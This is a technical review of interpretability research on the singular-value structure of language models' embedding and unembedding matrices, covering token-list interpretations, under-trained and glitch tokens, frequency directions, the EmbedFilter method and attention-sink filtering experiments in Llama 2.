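Qwen's Korean characters are a clearer case. Miyashita notes that they share a script but not a meaning, and that the cluster score doesn't distinguish between the two. Shared form can still be useful to a model, which has to write "RESULT" in some places and "result" in others. But the paper's abstract describes the findings as "interpretable semantic subspaces", and many of these lists are better evidence of grouping by spelling, script or punctuation than by meaning.

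The lists also leave out most of the vocabulary, since thirty lists of 20 contain at most 600 tokens, under 0.4% of the vocabulary in each model. Each list shows only one end of its vector, whichever the software happens to make positive. In the four-token model, such a list would show "cat" and "dog" but not "Paris" and "Rome". The reader might conclude that the direction is about animals, when it contrasts animals with cities.

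Perpendicular vectors can also have almost the same token list. The tokens "itſelf", "Monſieur" and "Jeſus" are near the top of the lists for Gemma's first, fifth and sixth singular vectors, with scores between 0.88 and 0.90. A tight group of tokens can score highly on several vectors if its centre has a sizeable component along each. The singular vectors don't divide Gemma's vocabulary into separate groups, so it would be misleading to call any one of these three "the long-s direction".

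In Qwen, the second to twentieth singular values fall only from 22.88 to 14.31, so a small change in the weights could mix neighbouring vectors and change their token lists. GPT-OSS has the same problem with its fifteenth to twentieth values, which fall only from 5.40 to 5.07.

### What raises the cluster score

The tokens in a list all score highly on the same direction, which alone raises their similarity to one another. Suppose two rows each have a cosine of 0.5 with the singular vector and are otherwise orthogonal. Their cosine with each other is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, which equals Qwen's mean score. Cosines of about 0.37 with the singular vector would be enough to produce GPT-OSS's mean of 0.14.

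The size of this effect depends on how the rows are arranged. If they had equal lengths and pointed in random directions, the top 20 tokens on any direction would score only about 0.005 in a matrix of GPT-OSS's shape and 0.01 in one of Qwen's. The measured scores are far higher, so these matrices do have structure. But clustered rows would also raise scores on many directions unrelated to the decomposition. Miyashita gives no random-direction baseline, so readers cannot tell how much of any score is specific to the singular vectors.

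A suitable baseline would be to compute the same score for the top 20 tokens on random directions in the hidden space. A second baseline would take random directions only from the span of the 30 leading singular vectors, to test whether the singular vectors score higher than other directions in the same subspace.

Cluster scores can also be misleading when comparing models. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, noticed that the rows of the embedding matrix in the first Gemma models are all very similar. If Gemma-2-2B has the same property, any set of its tokens would have a high cluster score. For example, if a vector common to all tokens makes up half of each row's squared length, two otherwise unrelated tokens have a cosine of 0.5. Subtracting the average row before computing the score would remove the shared part without changing any prediction.

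Miyashita doesn't do this, so Gemma's mean of 0.39 may partly reflect a component that the softmax ignores. The paper instead interprets high scores as a sign of stable, controllable output. It also states that intervening on a few leading directions would be enough to steer Gemma's vocabulary, but reports no such intervention. It further suggests that Google trained the model to concentrate its spectrum in this way, though it labels this suggestion as unverified speculation.

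### Tokens the model has rarely seen

A token can be in the vocabulary but rarely appear in the training text, because developers choose the vocabulary first, often using different data. Land and Bartolo call such tokens under-trained. They found many in the Gemma and Qwen families, including many tokens with the long s (ſ) in Gemma and, in Qwen, Korean characters that are valid but never occur in normal text.

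This suggests almost the opposite of Miyashita's explanation for the same two clusters. The long-s words may stand out because the model saw very few of them, even though the data used to build the vocabulary contained enough to create the tokens. The evidence is indirect because Land and Bartolo tested the first Gemma models and Qwen1.5, while Miyashita used later versions. Land and Bartolo also don't report that all long-s or Korean tokens are under-trained.

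Training explains why such tokens would form a tight cluster. At each position, if a token $t$ is not the correct answer, its unembedding row changes in proportion to $-p_t h$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave it and $h$ is the hidden state. A token that never occurs is never correct, so its row always moves away from the current hidden state. All unseen tokens therefore move in much the same direction, opposite to the average hidden state. This raises their cosines with one another and would raise the cluster score of any vector that lists them.

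Such a direction could still be useful to the model. Land and Bartolo suggest that it lets the model give very low logits to all the tokens that are never correct. Ordinary hidden states would then point away from the end whose tokens are listed. A reader of the list would label the direction "old spelling", although the model would be using it to keep those spellings out of the output.

Under-trained tokens also complicate Miyashita's claim about safety. The token lists for several of Qwen's vectors include words that Miyashita withholds as ethically inappropriate. Because these words appear on leading vectors, Miyashita infers that they were over-represented in the training data. That inference fails if rare tokens can also dominate leading vectors. Miyashita recommends the method as a standard check before a model's release, but outside readers can't check these lists. Finding no inappropriate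 words would also mean little on its own, because the lists contain so few tokens.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Miyashita also compared the base versions of Gemma and Qwen with the instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests. In Gemma, the lists were unchanged and every cluster score changed by less than 0.003. In Qwen, the lists for some vectors contained only brackets and punctuation in the base model but words from several languages in the tuned model. The second vector's score fell from 0.33 to 0.23.

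The Gemma result is good evidence that tuning barely changed the leading part of its unembedding. Miyashita concludes that tuning gave some of Qwen's directions new content, but there are other explanations. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the two lists might show opposite ends of the same direction. Small changes to the weights could also have mixed or reordered neighbouring vectors on Qwen's plateau. Comparing the directions themselves, or the angles between the two leading subspaces, would distinguish a real reorganisation from these artefacts.

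The withheld words appeared in both versions of Qwen, which supports the narrower claim that tuning didn't remove them from the leading vectors. The tuned model may still be unlikely to produce them, because tuning can make a token very improbable by changing the layers that compute the hidden state, without changing the token's unembedding row.

### Finding glitch tokens

Some under-trained tokens are glitch tokens, which cause strange output when they appear in a prompt. Miyashita looks for them with a Weighted Projection Score, which for token $t$ is

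$$\mathrm{WPS}(t) = \sum_i \sigma_i\,|U_{ti}| = \sum_i |w_t \cdot v_i|.$$

The second form follows from the decomposition because $\sigma_i U_{ti}$ is the coordinate of the token's row along $v_i$. The score sums the absolute values of these coordinates over all directions, although the paper presents it as a measure of how strongly a token takes part in the dominant ones. For rows with coordinates spread over many directions, the score is roughly proportional to the row's length, which can be computed without a singular value decomposition.

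The method flags tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the mean. In GPT-OSS it flagged 9,819 tokens, or 4.88% of the vocabulary. They included unused entries reserved at the end of the vocabulary, Chinese lottery spam and one Chinese string that users had already reported as a glitch token. Gemma's lowest-scoring tokens were mainly single characters and control codes, which Miyashita regards as redundant entries rather than true glitch tokens. Miyashita acknowledges not having tested the method against labelled glitch tokens.

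Land and Bartolo did more to check their candidates. For models with separate input and output matrices, they used the length of each token's row in the input matrix, because training doesn't update the row of a token that never occurs, except that many training methods gradually shrink it towards zero. For tied models, they measured how close each row was to the average row of known unused tokens. They then prompted the models to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens and confirmed a token if its probability stayed below 1%. Typically 5–50% of the candidates were confirmed. In OLMo, an open model, their measures also correlated with how often each token appeared in the training data. A score computed from weights alone can therefore be informative about individual tokens, but establishing this required testing the models' behaviour and counting tokens in the training data.

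### A different meaning in each dataset

Lists of top examples have misled researchers elsewhere. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined a language model that produces one vector for a whole sentence. They took 624,712 sentences from four datasets. For individual coordinates of the vector (neurons), they read the ten sentences with the highest values in each dataset.

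Neuron 221 seemed to have an obvious meaning in each dataset. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also included random directions and random sets of sentences, without telling the annotators which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sentence sets. So the patterns were mostly real similarities between sentences, but they were no reason to prefer a neuron to a random direction.

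They give three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of the space, so the most extreme sentences in each come from different places. Nearby sentences tend to be similar, so those extreme sentences often share a theme even if the direction doesn't represent it. People also over-interpret, to very different degrees. One annotator recorded 23 patterns across 40 directions, while another recorded 40 across 25.

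These results seem to conflict with those from GPT-2, where random matrices gave no readable lists. But a pattern in the BERT study had to fit only three of the ten sentences, while Millidge and Black wanted most of the tokens to fit. Sentences also share more kinds of properties than single tokens do. The BERT study shows that a readable list is not enough to establish that a direction is meaningful, but it didn't test singular vectors, so it can't show that their lists are illusions.

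A vocabulary is a single dataset in this sense, and an unusual one because it gives rare fragments the same weight as common words. Listing the top tokens again from only the 10,000 most common, or from only the words of one language, would be equivalent to using a second dataset. If the top tokens for Gemma's first vector were then something other than old spellings, the original label would describe a small part of the vocabulary rather than the direction.

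Some directions in BERT have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences into five groups by their value on a neuron and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the trend was steady in all four datasets. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would show a steady trend in a single dataset, and far fewer would in all four. This test uses the whole range of a direction instead of its extreme end and would be easy to adapt to singular vectors.

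### From a list to a test of use

A token list is best treated as a hypothesis about what a direction represents. It comes from the weights alone, so it can't show how often real hidden states point along the direction, which end they point towards, or whether removing the direction would change the output.

Millidge and Black tested one such hypothesis. They deleted the "fire" vector from an attention head in layer 22 by subtracting its component, $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, from the head's matrix. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", this lowered the probability of "fire" much more than deleting other vectors from the same head did, and deleting the "ice" vector raised it. This is causal evidence, from a single example, that the direction's role in the head roughly matches its token list. Deleting one vector rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers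 do similar work.

Gemma's first vector could be tested the same way, to separate two explanations that fit the published list equally well. If the model uses the vector to write old spellings, removing it should make long-s words less likely in transcripts of old books. If the model uses it to suppress tokens that hardly ever appeared in training, removing it should make long-s words more likely in modern text.

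## Correlations with frequency, position and human ratings

A correlation compares words' scores on a direction with an independent measure, such as word frequency or human ratings. Several researchers also removed the directions and measured what got better or worse.

### Frequency in older word vectors

The top tokens for the first singular vectors of GPT-2's internal matrices were often very common or very rare. Researchers had already seen this pattern in word2vec and similar methods, which give each word one fixed vector. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that every set of word vectors they tested had a large average vector, about a sixth to a half the length of a typical word vector. After they subtracted it, a handful of the 300 principal components still accounted for much of the variance. A plot of the first two components showed a gradient between common and rare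 words.

One proposed method subtracts the average vector and then removes about one top component per hundred dimensions, the reverse of ordinary compression, which discards the smallest components. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains why this might help. Cosine similarity adds up the products of two words' scores on all the components, so a large component that tracks frequency can outweigh the rest.

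Suppose the first coordinate tracks frequency and the second tracks meaning, with "doctor" at $(3, 1)$, "physician" at $(-3, 1)$ and "river" at $(3, -1)$. The cosine between "doctor" and "physician" is −0.8, and the cosine between "doctor" and "river" is 0.8. Removing the first coordinate changes these cosines to 1 and −1.

Mu and Viswanath removed three components from the word2vec word vectors and two from the GloVe word vectors. Agreement with human similarity ratings rose by an average of 1.7 points out of 100 across seven datasets of word pairs, though GloVe gained 5.6 points on a dataset of rare words and lost 2.6 on the oldest dataset. Scores on analogy questions rose by only 0.4 points. Mu and Viswanath suggest this is because solving an analogy subtracts one word vector from another, which already cancels part of what the vectors share.

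These gains show that the leading components interfere with cosine similarity, but frequency may not be the reason. Removing the components also spreads the vectors more evenly around the space, which could help by itself.

Vectors that are unevenly spread in this way are called anisotropic. They crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Anisotropy persists in current models. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that GPT-OSS-120B, the most anisotropic of six recent large models, is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next. Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is a problem. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review work which found that some measures of anisotropy are unreliable, and that spreading vectors perfectly evenly can be incompatible with clustering them.

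### Variance and usefulness

In *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested whether components with more variance are more useful. They split the 300 components of GloVe, word2vec and fastText into the top, middle and bottom hundred by variance, averaged the word vectors in each sentence, and trained a linear classifier on nine tasks.

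In GloVe, the top hundred components held 53% of the variance and the bottom hundred 10%, but their accuracy on one sentiment task was 70.7% and 67.6%, and the middle hundred reached 73.0%. Raunak and colleagues conclude that variance is a poor guide to usefulness. It is a poor guide to the size of the differences in accuracy, but the top hundred still beat the bottom hundred in 25 of 27 comparisons. The tasks are also imperfect tests of meaning, since random word vectors classified questions with 70.0% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the full GloVe vectors.

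Raunak and colleagues used one GloVe component at a time to predict two syntactic properties of a sentence, the depth of its parse tree and the sequence of its main constituents. Accuracy averaged 18.4% on the first task (chance is 12.5%) and 6.7% on the second (chance is 5%), with no trend from the first component to the last. The best component for each task was among the last hundred, but the best of 300 noisy scores would often fall there by luck, so the lack of a trend is better evidence.

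Removing the top five components lowered accuracy in 14 of 27 comparisons. In translation systems initialized with fastText vectors, removing the top four lowered the Galician-to-English translation score from 15.9 to 13.2, with smaller losses for Azerbaijani and Belarusian.

The results probably differ because a trained classifier can give an unhelpful direction a weight of zero, while cosine similarity can't. Removing a large frequency component can therefore improve cosine similarity results even if it also removes information that a classifier could have used. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mu and Viswanath found improvements in 34 of 40 comparisons with neural classifiers.

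### A frequency direction in the unembedding

When a language model has little context, predicting tokens in proportion to their frequency is a sensible default. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a single hidden-state direction that produces this default. They used least squares to find the vector $d$ whose logits, $Wd$, best match the log token frequencies in a large public corpus, up to an added constant.

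After softmax turned the logits into probabilities, the match was close in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. It was poor in untrained models, where the direction did little better than assigning every token equal probability. In Pythia, the error fell tenfold within a few hundred training steps. A frequency gradient was also visible in the first two principal components of every unembedding.

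Any final hidden state $y$ then splits into a part along $d$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$y = \lambda d + y_{\text{context}}, \qquad p(t) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(t)^{\lambda}\, e^{(W y_{\text{context}})_t}.$$

The frequency term has full weight when $\lambda$ is 1 and disappears when $\lambda$ is 0. Across 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ started high and fell as the context grew. It stayed high when the tokens were shuffled and jumped back up when one article was spliced onto another, so the length of the context doesn't explain the decline.

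Liu and colleagues also changed $\lambda$ directly. Reducing it improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems, while increasing it, or making changes of matched size along random directions, made the model worse. This is causal evidence that the direction has a role, but they selected it for frequency, not variance. $\lambda$ also does not fully measure the model's reliance on frequency. Two perpendicular hidden vectors can produce correlated logits because $W$ stretches some directions more than others, so $y_{\text{context}}$ may still favour common tokens when $\lambda$ is zero.

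The relation between frequency and geometry also varies with training. Bernas and colleagues measured how far each token's input embedding deviated from its average position across later training checkpoints. In Pythia and SmolLM2, more common tokens deviated less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and deviation. In two EuroBERT models, whose training text balances many languages, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1.

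### Frequent tokens at both ends of the spectrum

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, arrived at almost the same vector for a different purpose. They wanted to use language models to produce text embeddings (single vectors that each represent a whole text) for tasks such as search. When they applied the logit lens to these vectors, the top tokens were mostly punctuation or words like "the" and "in", whatever the text was about.

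To find out where this comes from, they reconstructed an "average token". This is the hidden state whose logits come closest to the log frequencies $\ell$ of tokens in a corpus. The pseudo-inverse of the unembedding, which solves this least-squares problem, gives

$$\hat h = \sum_i \frac{u_i \cdot \ell}{\sigma_i}\, v_i.$$

They then removed one singular direction at a time and measured how much the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens changed. If $K$ is this set of tokens and $\hat\ell = W\hat h$ are the logits before the removal, the formula above implies that the relative shift is

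$$\Delta_i = \frac{|u_i \cdot \ell|\,\sum_{t \in K} |U_{ti}|}{\sum_{t \in K} |\hat\ell_t|}.$$

The singular value has cancelled. In the four-token model, suppose the animals are common, with centred log frequencies $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. The average token is then $(\tfrac13, 0)$. If cat and Paris are the common tokens instead, it is $(0, 1)$. The second vector is three times as long, but removing either one changes each logit by 1. A large shift at the bottom of the spectrum therefore means that the token scores on those directions line up with frequency, and is not just a result of dividing by small singular values.

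In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, Wu and colleagues found large shifts at both ends of the spectrum, which they call the edge spectrum, and small shifts in the middle. Frequency may therefore have a single direction in the hidden space, as Liu and colleagues found, without having its own singular vector or band.

Adding a constant $c$ to every log frequency doesn't affect the softmax, but it adds $c\sum_t U_{ti}$ to $u_i \cdot \ell$, which can be large if most tokens have the same sign on direction $i$. Wu and colleagues leave the constant out on the grounds that it doesn't alter the spectral properties, but it can alter $\Delta_i$. Centring the unembedding first would remove the added term.

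They also report that the ends of the spectrum affected rare and randomly chosen tokens much less. Part of that difference could come from dividing by log frequency. A token that makes up 1% of a corpus has a log frequency of −4.6, while one that occurs once in ten million tokens has −16.1, so the same change in logits would count about 3.5 times as much for the common token. This doesn't affect the contrast between the ends and the middle of the spectrum, which compares the same tokens.

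### EmbedFilter

Wu and colleagues used this finding to build a spectral filter called EmbedFilter. It projects each text embedding onto consecutive singular directions from the middle of the unembedding's spectrum and discards both ends. The filter needs no training, and storing only the coordinates along the kept directions reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of two, four or eight.

They tested it on 49 datasets from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), using embeddings from two existing prompting methods. PromptEOL prompts the model to summarise a sentence in one word, and ECHO repeats the text so that tokens in the second copy can attend to all of the first. The table gives average scores out of 100, with the relative gain in brackets.

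| Model and prompt | Unfiltered | Half kept | Quarter kept | Eighth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PromptEOL | 50.1 | 54.6 (+9.0%) | 53.5 (+6.8%) | 51.4 (+2.7%) |
| Qwen, ECHO | 46.0 | 52.6 (+14.1%) | 51.5 (+11.9%) | 49.4 (+7.4%) |
| Llama, PromptEOL | 55.1 | 56.8 (+3.0%) | 56.8 (+3.0%) | 56.5 (+2.4%) |
| Llama, ECHO | 53.5 | 57.7 (+7.8%) | 57.3 (+7.1%) | 56.6 (+5.8%) |
| Mistral, PromptEOL | 49.5 | 51.5 (+4.1%) | 52.3 (+5.6%) | 52.4 (+5.8%) |
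| Mistral, ECHO | 53.2 | 56.1 (+5.4%) | 56.3 (+5.7%) | 55.8 (+4.9%) |

The paper's headline gain of 14.1% (6.5 points) is the largest of the eighteen, and comes from the smallest model and the weakest baseline. The median gain is just under 6%.

The gains also depend heavily on the task. With half the directions kept, retrieval improved by an average of 7.1 points across the six set-ups, but classification improved by only 0.8. With an eighth kept, retrieval was still 5.5 points better than without the filter, but classification was worse in all six set-ups. Retrieval ranks texts by the similarity of their vectors, whereas the benchmark trains a classifier for each classification task. The older word vectors showed much the same split.

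For Qwen with PromptEOL, Wu and colleagues compared several ways of halving the number of dimensions.

| Processing | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1 |
| EmbedFilter (both ends removed) | 54.6 |
| Directions with the largest logit shifts removed | 54.2 |
| Bottom half of the spectrum removed | 53.2 |
| Whitening | 53.0 |
| Random half of the coordinates kept | 49.3 |
| Top half of the spectrum removed | 47.5 |
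| Middle of the spectrum removed | 47.1 |

The gain depends on which directions the filter removes, since dropping random coordinates didn't help. Frequency plausibly explains part of the gain, because removing the directions with the largest logit shifts worked almost as well as EmbedFilter. Wu and colleagues call that variant the theoretical upper bound of their method, although EmbedFilter scored slightly higher.

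### Is the middle band semantic?

After filtering, the logit lens gave more relevant tokens, such as "activations" and "hidden", for a passage about the lens itself. The results support a weaker conclusion than that the middle of the spectrum contains the meaning.

Removing only the bottom half of the spectrum, which keeps the directions with the largest singular values, produced most of the improvement. Removing only the top half made the embeddings worse than using no filter. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the top directions, because each half includes much of the middle of the spectrum, but it shows that the two halves don't contribute equally.

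For Mistral, the kept band isn't really in the middle of the spectrum. It starts at direction 128 of 4,096, according to the paper's appendix, which gives no reason. If the band is continuous, the version that keeps an eighth of the directions covers 128 to 640, all in the top 16% of the spectrum. This version had the best Mistral score with PromptEOL.

Whitening achieved about two thirds of EmbedFilter's gain, although it needed a separate set of sentences for calibration. It evens out the variance of the embeddings without using token frequencies, so reducing anisotropy may account for much of EmbedFilter's benefit, whatever the removed directions represent. The paper doesn't report results for the even simpler baseline of subtracting the average text embedding.

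Keeping a random half of Qwen's coordinates lowered the score by only 0.8 points, so almost any large subspace retains most of the information these tasks need. The middle band contains enough of it to do well. Showing that it contains more than other bands would require centring the embeddings, then comparing bands of equal width with random subspaces of the same size, using trained classifiers as well as cosine similarity.

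The safest reading is that the ends of the spectrum interfere with comparisons between texts. They may still be important for other purposes. Xu finds, for example, that the smallest directions matter disproportionately for predicting the next token.

### Position in the text

Hidden states also vary with a token's position. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate this from the content of the text by taking averages. For text $c$ and position $t$, they write the hidden state at a given layer as

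$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ across all texts minus $\mu$, and $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average over text $c$ minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, with values 1 and 3 at the two positions of one text, and 5 and 9 in another. The overall average is 4.5, the position effects are −1.5 and 1.5, the text effects are −2.5 and 2.5, and each residual is either 0.5 or −0.5.

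The position vectors formed a smooth curve, often a spiral, in a subspace of only about 8 to 13 dimensions. This position effect is probably real. Random walks can also produce smooth curves, but independent drift in each text would mostly cancel in an average over thousands of texts. The effect also appeared in BLOOM when the input was random tokens. The spiral shape is less informative, because Song and Zhong prove that any sufficiently smooth set of position vectors can be approximated by a few low-frequency waves.

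Position accounts for more of the variance in some models than in others. Song and Zhong divided the largest singular value of the position vectors by that of the centred hidden states. On web text, the ratio averaged 0.84 across the layers of GPT-2, 0.30 in BLOOM, and between 0.07 and 0.21 in Llama 2. The difference is probably because GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each input embedding, while the other two encode position inside attention. The top components of GPT-2's hidden states therefore probably reflect position rather than meaning.

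Song and Zhong also describe the position and text vectors as nearly orthogonal, which would let a model handle the two separately. This holds in GPT-2, where the cosine measure was about 0.05, below the roughly 0.1 expected from random vectors. The measure was about 0.15 in BLOOM and 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2, so in those models the two kinds of vector overlap more than random vectors would.

Some evidence suggests that attention uses the position subspace. In many of GPT-2's attention heads, the largest entries of the matrix that compares tokens were concentrated in the leading position directions, apart from a separate diagonal part. In more than 43% of heads, the position part alone gave the highest score to the current token at most positions. Because the position curve is smooth, nearby tokens also score highly, which could explain why so many heads attend to neighbouring tokens. This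 evidence comes from weights and averages, not from intervening on the subspace.

### Human ratings of words

The closest match between a low-dimensional subspace and human judgement comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, whose 28 semantic directions appeared earlier as examples of overlapping features. They built each direction, such as cruel to kind, from ten pairs of opposites by subtracting the negative word's embedding from the positive word's, scaling the differences to length one, and averaging them. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, which may include part of the frequency signal.

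The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, with about 24 ratings per word on each scale. The scales are strongly related. For example, words that people rate as soft also tend to be rated as kind. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that three factors summarise such ratings fairly well: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

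Kozlowski and colleagues found something similar in the embeddings. They computed the cosine similarity between each of 301 words and each of 28 directions, then applied principal component analysis to the resulting table. Three components explained 40–55% of the variance. In the Gemma-3 models, the first was clearly evaluation and the third was roughly activity. The second was closer to vibrancy than potency, with "spicy" and "fiery" at one end and "plain" and "slow" at the other.

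The researchers therefore built meaning into this analysis before the decomposition, by choosing the scales, the opposites and the words. The decomposition only summarised the resulting 28 columns. The 40–55% is a share of the variance in that table, not in the embedding matrix. The three components could account for a tiny part of the embedding's total variance, and the result doesn't imply that they match its leading singular vectors.

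Some reduction would also occur by chance. If the 28 columns were unrelated, each component would hold 3.6% of the variance in an unlimited sample. With 301 words, the largest would hold about 6%, so three would hold less than 20%. The observed share is well above that. Directions between random pairs of words would be a fairer baseline, because word embeddings are anisotropic and even those directions might give correlated columns.

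The agreement with the survey is better evidence that the structure is semantic. For Gemma-3-12B, the correlations between scales in the embedding table had a correlation of 0.82 with those in the human ratings. The cosine similarities between the directions also followed the survey, at 0.76. Whitening the embeddings reduced the average correlation between word positions and human ratings by about 20%, which suggests that some of the overlap it removes is meaningful. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

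Shifting a word also had side effects, as when "winter" became kinder as well as more beautiful. Kozlowski and colleagues moved each word's embedding by 35% of its length, then rescaled it to its original length. They averaged the model's choices between opposites over ten pairs and both orders of presentation. In the smallest Gemma model, the side effects reached about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales. They were smaller but still clear in the larger models.

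Some of this follows from geometry. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, moving a word's embedding along one by 35% of its length also moves it along the other by about 10%. The experiment also shows that the model's answers respond to that second movement.

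## Filtering experiments inside the network

EmbedFilter removed bands from finished text embeddings. Removing a band partway through a model's computation tests more directly what the model uses, because the later layers have to work without it. Cancedda did this in 2024 with the Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and concluded that the unembedding's bottom band mainly enables attention sinks. The experiments show this role for certain tokens and layers, but not for the whole band.

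### The filters

Cancedda's initial idea was that a model could store long-range information in the bottom band without disturbing the next prediction, since signals there barely affect the logits. The weights of some attention heads and MLPs allow them to write mainly into this band. But they might do so because their output is useless and does the least harm there. If so, removing the band should leave the loss almost unchanged.

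The basic filter keeps the top $k$ of the twenty bands and removes the rest. One version uses the bands of the unembedding and another those of the embedding. A third, combined filter removes only what lies low in both spectra:

$$x - P_uP_e\,x,$$

where $P_e$ and $P_u$ project onto the lowest bands of the embedding and the unembedding. This filter is much gentler. If the two bottom bands were unrelated, the double projection would contain on average 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of a typical vector's squared length.

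Cancedda applied the filters to either the output of a single MLP or the whole hidden state after a given layer. The test set was 405 English prompts from a web crawl, totaling 13,268 tokens.

### The last 5% of directions

In the 13B model, filtering the MLPs at layers 0 and 3 (counting from zero) raised the loss far more than filtering any other MLP. At layer 3, Cancedda restored the directions one band at a time, and the loss recovered only with the last 5%. Even the combined filter raised the loss more than removing random directions did.

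Filtering the whole hidden state gave a similar result. Removing even a few bands after layer 3 raised the loss considerably, and the combined filter did more damage than a random one until between layers 20 and 25. The random filters removed the same number of dimensions but were not matched for the length of the change to the hidden state.

The MLP at layer 0 behaved differently. With the embedding's bands, the loss stayed around 9 (uniform guessing among 32,000 tokens would give 10.4) until the filter kept about 90% of the directions. With the unembedding's bands, the loss fell steadily once the filter kept about 40%. This MLP therefore writes mostly to directions with small singular values in the embedding, but not in the unembedding.

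### Tracing the effect to the first token

Llama 2 places a special token at the beginning of every text. Nothing comes before it, so its hidden states are the same for every prompt. In the 13B model, the MLP at layer 3 adds a very long vector to this token's hidden state, almost entirely within the unembedding's bottom band. The vector stays until the last few layers, which replace it with a prediction of the text's first word. In the 7B model, the MLP at layer 1 adds the vector, and in the 70B model, the MLPs at layers 2 and 8 build it in two steps.

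To test whether this vector explained the damage, Cancedda replaced each token's filtered bands with those from the token at the same position in another prompt, instead of deleting them. This swap disturbs every position except the first, where the two prompts have identical hidden states. The loss no longer dropped sharply when Cancedda restored the last 5% of directions. When Cancedda instead filtered only the first token, the sharp drop reappeared.

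Together these experiments are strong evidence that the first token causes the effect, but weaker evidence that the bottom band is unimportant elsewhere. A swap replaces a component with a realistic one, so it preserves anything in the band that is similar across texts. It therefore tests only whether the band contains important information specific to one text.

### Why attention needs a sink

At position $t$, an attention head gives a weight $a_s$ to the current token and each earlier one. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The head then adds

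$$\sum_{s \le t} a_s\, M h_s$$

to the hidden state, where $h_s$ is the normalised hidden state at position $s$ and $M$ is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. A head that specialises in computer code has nothing useful to add to a recipe, but its weights must still add up to 1. It disturbs the recipe least if nearly all the weight falls on a token for which $Mh_s$ is close to zero.

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Cancedda found that in every head of Llama 2, $Mh_s$ is much shorter for the first token than for other tokens. Suppose its length is 0.05 for the first token and 1 for the others. If the first token receives 95% of the attention weight, the head's output has length at most $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.10$. The first token's small contribution also lies mostly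 in the bottom band, where it has little effect on the logits.

The long vector helps the first token attract this attention. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), which studied Llama and Qwen models, reports that normalisation turns a hidden state with a few enormous entries into a sparse and nearly constant vector. Later heads therefore receive almost the same input from that token every time. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys are unusually short but point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the attention scores are still high.

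Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which repeated attention blends the tokens' information too much. This is compatible with Cancedda's account, since a head that adds almost nothing does little mixing. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes a competing explanation, in which a sink copies a large feature onto the tokens that attend to it, and this tag lets later layers group those tokens.

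The attention weights look much the same in both cases. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both kinds of sink in image transformers by examining what the sinks contributed. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these to zero hardly changed the model's final representations. Others had values of normal length and added a shared vector to many positions, so removing their contribution changed the representations. Cancedda measured short outputs for Llama 2's first token, which puts it closer to the first kind.

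The need for a sink also depends on the model's design. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) discusses models that multiply each attention output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, which can switch a head off. In earlier work by other researchers, such a gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The Qwen3-Next models use this design, and Cancedda's filters might give quite different results on them.

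### Preserving the sink

If the bottom band matters mainly because of the sink, removing other bands should do little harm as long as the bottom one remains. Cancedda tested this with a filter that keeps the top $k$ bands and the bottom band but removes those in between. Removing bands 15 to 19, a quarter of all directions, after layer 12 of the 13B model raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74.

The 0.27 rise in loss means that the geometric mean of the model's probability for the correct token falls by about 24%, so the removed bands contain something the model uses. Cancedda describes the resulting loss as low, which is true compared with filters that remove the sink. The filter gave similar results on the 7B and 70B models, and on a sample of 117 programming prompts.

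The contrast was clearer in generated text. Cancedda filtered the hidden state after layer 3, keeping 90% of the directions, and gave the model a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska. The model wrote coherent sentences about grizzly bears when the filter preserved the sink, but produced fragments such as "the 15, the 16, the 15" with the combined filter. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens.

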